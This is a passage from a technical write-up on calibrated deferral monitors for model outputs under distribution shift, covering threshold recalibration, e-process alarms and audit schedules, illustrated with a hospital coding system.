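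With a longer record, the monitor releases more wrong outputs after the model breaks down. If it starts from 1,000 error-free calibration cases, it releases 61 wrong outputs in a row. Kotte's theorem still holds, because it limits the average risk of all past cases above the threshold, not the risk of the next case. The monitor therefore does not control released errors under arbitrary shift, contrary to Kotte's claim.

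The monitor had no violations in the 16 dataset transfers because it released essentially nothing in any of them. In most of the other tests, the base risk was below the target, so releasing everything would have met the target. A more informative test used a model calibrated on news text and applied to social media posts, with a base risk of 44% and a target of 40%. The monitor deferred 44% of the outputs and met the target.

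Full feedback still has a practical advantage, because the system can learn how accurate the model is in a range of scores without releasing any outputs in that range. A hospital gets the opposite of the feedback in Kotte's argument. It has labels for deferred lists but none for released ones, so it can't detect a burst without audits.

### A stricter threshold after an alarm

In October 2026, Saeed and colleagues tested a system that becomes more cautious when it detects a shift. They approved one threshold on the original tasks and another on two datasets that stood in for future shifts. The system applies the stricter of the two to unfamiliar inputs and, after an alarm, to all inputs.

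With a target error rate of 10%, the system answered 33.3% of shifted inputs on a 0.6-billion-parameter model, and 5.2% of those answers were wrong on average. On a 4-billion-parameter model, it answered 60.1%, with 6.2% wrong. The error rate still exceeded the target in 4 of 27 tests on the smaller model and 6 of 27 on the larger one, the same counts as with the original threshold alone. In many runs, the second threshold was no stricter than the original, so switching to it changed nothing.

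Using the stricter threshold for every input worked better, reducing the counts to 3 and 2. It also lowered the share of inputs the larger model answered to 52.7%. Saeed and colleagues noticed this only after seeing the results, so it needs confirmation on new data. At a 5% target, the system had no violations because it answered almost nothing (0.0% and 1.4% of shifted inputs).

One test removed the correct option from the list, so every remaining option was wrong. The system deferred only about 40% of these questions with either model and answered the rest. A new drug missing from a hospital's coding list could cause the same kind of failure.

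The system also retrains the model on labelled batches from new conditions. It keeps an update only if accuracy improves significantly on new held-out cases and falls by at most 5 percentage points on old cases. It then approves a new threshold for each condition, using 160 labelled cases if the condition is new. In one run after such updates, 11.6% of the smaller model's answers on the original tasks were wrong, above the 10% target. The larger model's error rate was 4.7%.

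### When to recalibrate or review everything

The hospital should defer every note to human review after any known change to the pipeline or to what counts as a correct list, without waiting for a statistical test. Full review should continue until a threshold passes on fresh labels. At 1,000 notes a day, one day of full review supplies enough labels for the exact binomial test.

The most direct way to detect unannounced changes is to run an e-process on the audit results, with the bets reversed so that wealth grows when errors are too common. With a 5% limit on the selective rate and b = 2, an audited error multiplies the wealth by 2.9 and a correct list multiplies it by 0.9. After a year with few errors, the wealth would be close to zero, and a later rise in errors would take a very long time to detect. The hospital can instead start a new process each month and raise the alarm when the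 wealth reaches 240. The chance of any false alarm in a year is then at most 12/240, or 5%.

If the selective error rate jumps to 15% at the start of a month, this alarm takes about 85 audits on average to go off, or about three days at 30 audits a day. With 600 releases a day, the hospital will have released roughly 250 wrong lists by then. More audits per day would shorten the delay. After an alarm, the hospital should switch to full review at once and recalibrate afterwards, because it doesn't know which scores it can still trust.

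Because shift detectors predict damage poorly, they should only trigger extra audits. Khosravi and Huo suggest restarting the approval process early if the Brier score stays more than 20% above its starting level. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability of a correct answer and the outcome (1 or 0). Computing it requires labels, so the hospital would have to use the audited and deferred lists together, with the audit weights.

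Each recalibration is also another chance to approve a bad threshold. With δ = 10% and a recalibration every month, the hospital should expect up to about one bad threshold a year. Khosravi and Huo divide δ among the restarts, with 61% for the first, 15% for the second and less for each later one, so a system that restarts often needs stronger evidence each time. A hospital that plans twelve recalibrations can split δ equally. For a 5% joint target and 1,000 notes, the exact test then allows 33 released errors instead of 40.
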